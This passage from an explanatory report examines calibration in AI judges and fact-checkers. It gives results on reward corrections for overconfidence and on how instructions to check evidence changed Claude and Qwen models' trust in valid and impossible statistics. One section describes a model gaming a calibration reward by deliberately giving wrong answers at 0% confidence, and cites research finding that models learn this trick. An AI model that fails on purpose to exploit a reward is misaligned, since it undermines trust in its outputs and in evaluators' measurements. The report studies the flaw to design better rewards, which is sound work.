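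| School mathematics | 88.4 points | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both methods helped and changed accuracy by less than two points, but the model was still far too confident on mathematics, where it got only about 11% of the answers right. The methods had small and mixed effects on how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a random right answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one (50% is chance). On the common-sense questions, this was 58% with ordinary training and 56% and 58% with the two corrections, so most of the improvement there came from lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On mathematics, it rose from 50% to 57% with the retrained reward model and to 53% with the adjusted reward. On common misconceptions, it rose from 54% to 58% with the retrained reward model but fell to 49% with the adjusted reward.

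The formula for the adjusted reward may partly explain why that method didn't do more to separate right answers from wrong ones. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model gets the highest expected reward by claiming 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% otherwise, never an intermediate value such as 70%. These methods change how a model expresses its own confidence, and Leng and colleagues didn't test whether it then interprets other people's hedges more fairly.

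### Instructions to check the evidence

Telling a model to be more careful can lower its trust in good and bad evidence alike. Pradhan and Goley repeated their four-source test with three added instructions. One was to evaluate all sources critically, which made no meaningful difference. Another was to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The last listed the exact checks needed, such as the width of a confidence interval, though a real user wouldn't know in advance which checks to list.

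The table shows how much the analyst influenced the model's estimate, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (full agreement).

| Model and statistics | No instruction | Check statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, impossible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, valid | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, impossible | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, valid | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

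Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket skepticism, because every reduction in trust in the impossible statistics came with some loss of trust in the valid ones. That seems too harsh for Opus, which became more selective with the simpler instruction. The gap between its trust in the valid statistics and its trust in the impossible ones grew from 0.01 to 0.20. Sonnet lost about as much trust in the valid statistics as in the impossible ones until it was given the checklist. But the checklist increased Qwen3 32B's trust in the impossible statistics by 0.12.

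An honest analyst still pays for these instructions. With the checklist, valid statistics lost 0.18 of their pull on Opus and 0.30 on Sonnet.

### Why a correction shouldn't reward every hedge

If judges gave extra credit for "I think", sources would soon add it to every claim. If the caretaker hedged every report, 75% of the hedged reports would be right, and the reader would be as badly off as when the caretaker hedged none. Hedges are useful only if a source uses them more when it is more likely to be wrong. A correction should therefore reward calibration, and reward hedging only where the evidence calls for it.

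A model can also exploit a badly designed reward for calibration. Suppose it states its confidence, c, and loses (1 − c)² points for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. If it has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence, it loses 0.21 points on average. But if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing, because it is perfectly calibrated even though its answer is useless.

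Adding a point for a right answer solves this. The honest model now averages 0.49 points and the deliberate failure still gets 0. But the bonus has to be large enough. If the confidence penalties were three times as big, a model with less than a two-thirds chance of being right would again do better by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn this kind of trick on real question sets when the reward allows it. They recommend rewards that meet three conditions:

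- Higher confidence earns more on right answers and less on wrong ones.
- Stating the true chance of being right earns the most on average.
- A better chance of being right always raises the best average reward available.

The last condition preserves a model's incentive to answer well. Judges of human sources need a similar condition, or an author could score well by making weak claims and admitting that they are weak.

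### Checks for people who run AI judges and fact-checking tools

- Give the judge right and wrong answers, each with and without a hedge, and repeat this after every model update. A correction should leave it at least as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it only raises the scores of everything hedged, the judge has swapped one bias for another.
- Count changed decisions as well as average scores, especially for cases near a cutoff.
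- Give the fact-checker original passages instead of summaries where possible. If it has to use summaries, check them against the sources. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six questions for this, including whether a summary drops words such as "may" or presents a hypothesis as a fact.
- Review each source's statistics separately before combining the sources. Models caught the most obvious impossible figure far more often that way. Nobody seems to have tested whether passing on the result improves the final verdict, so try it with valid statistics too.
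- Allow an "undecided" verdict, and make a wrong verdict cost more than an undecided one.
- For sources that come up often, record hedged and plain claims and what turned out to be true. This takes patience. If 70 of 100 hedged claims prove right, the source's real accuracy when hedging could still easily be 9 points higher or lower.
- Publish the results of these tests, so that authors and candidates can see whether admitting a specific limitation will cost them anything.
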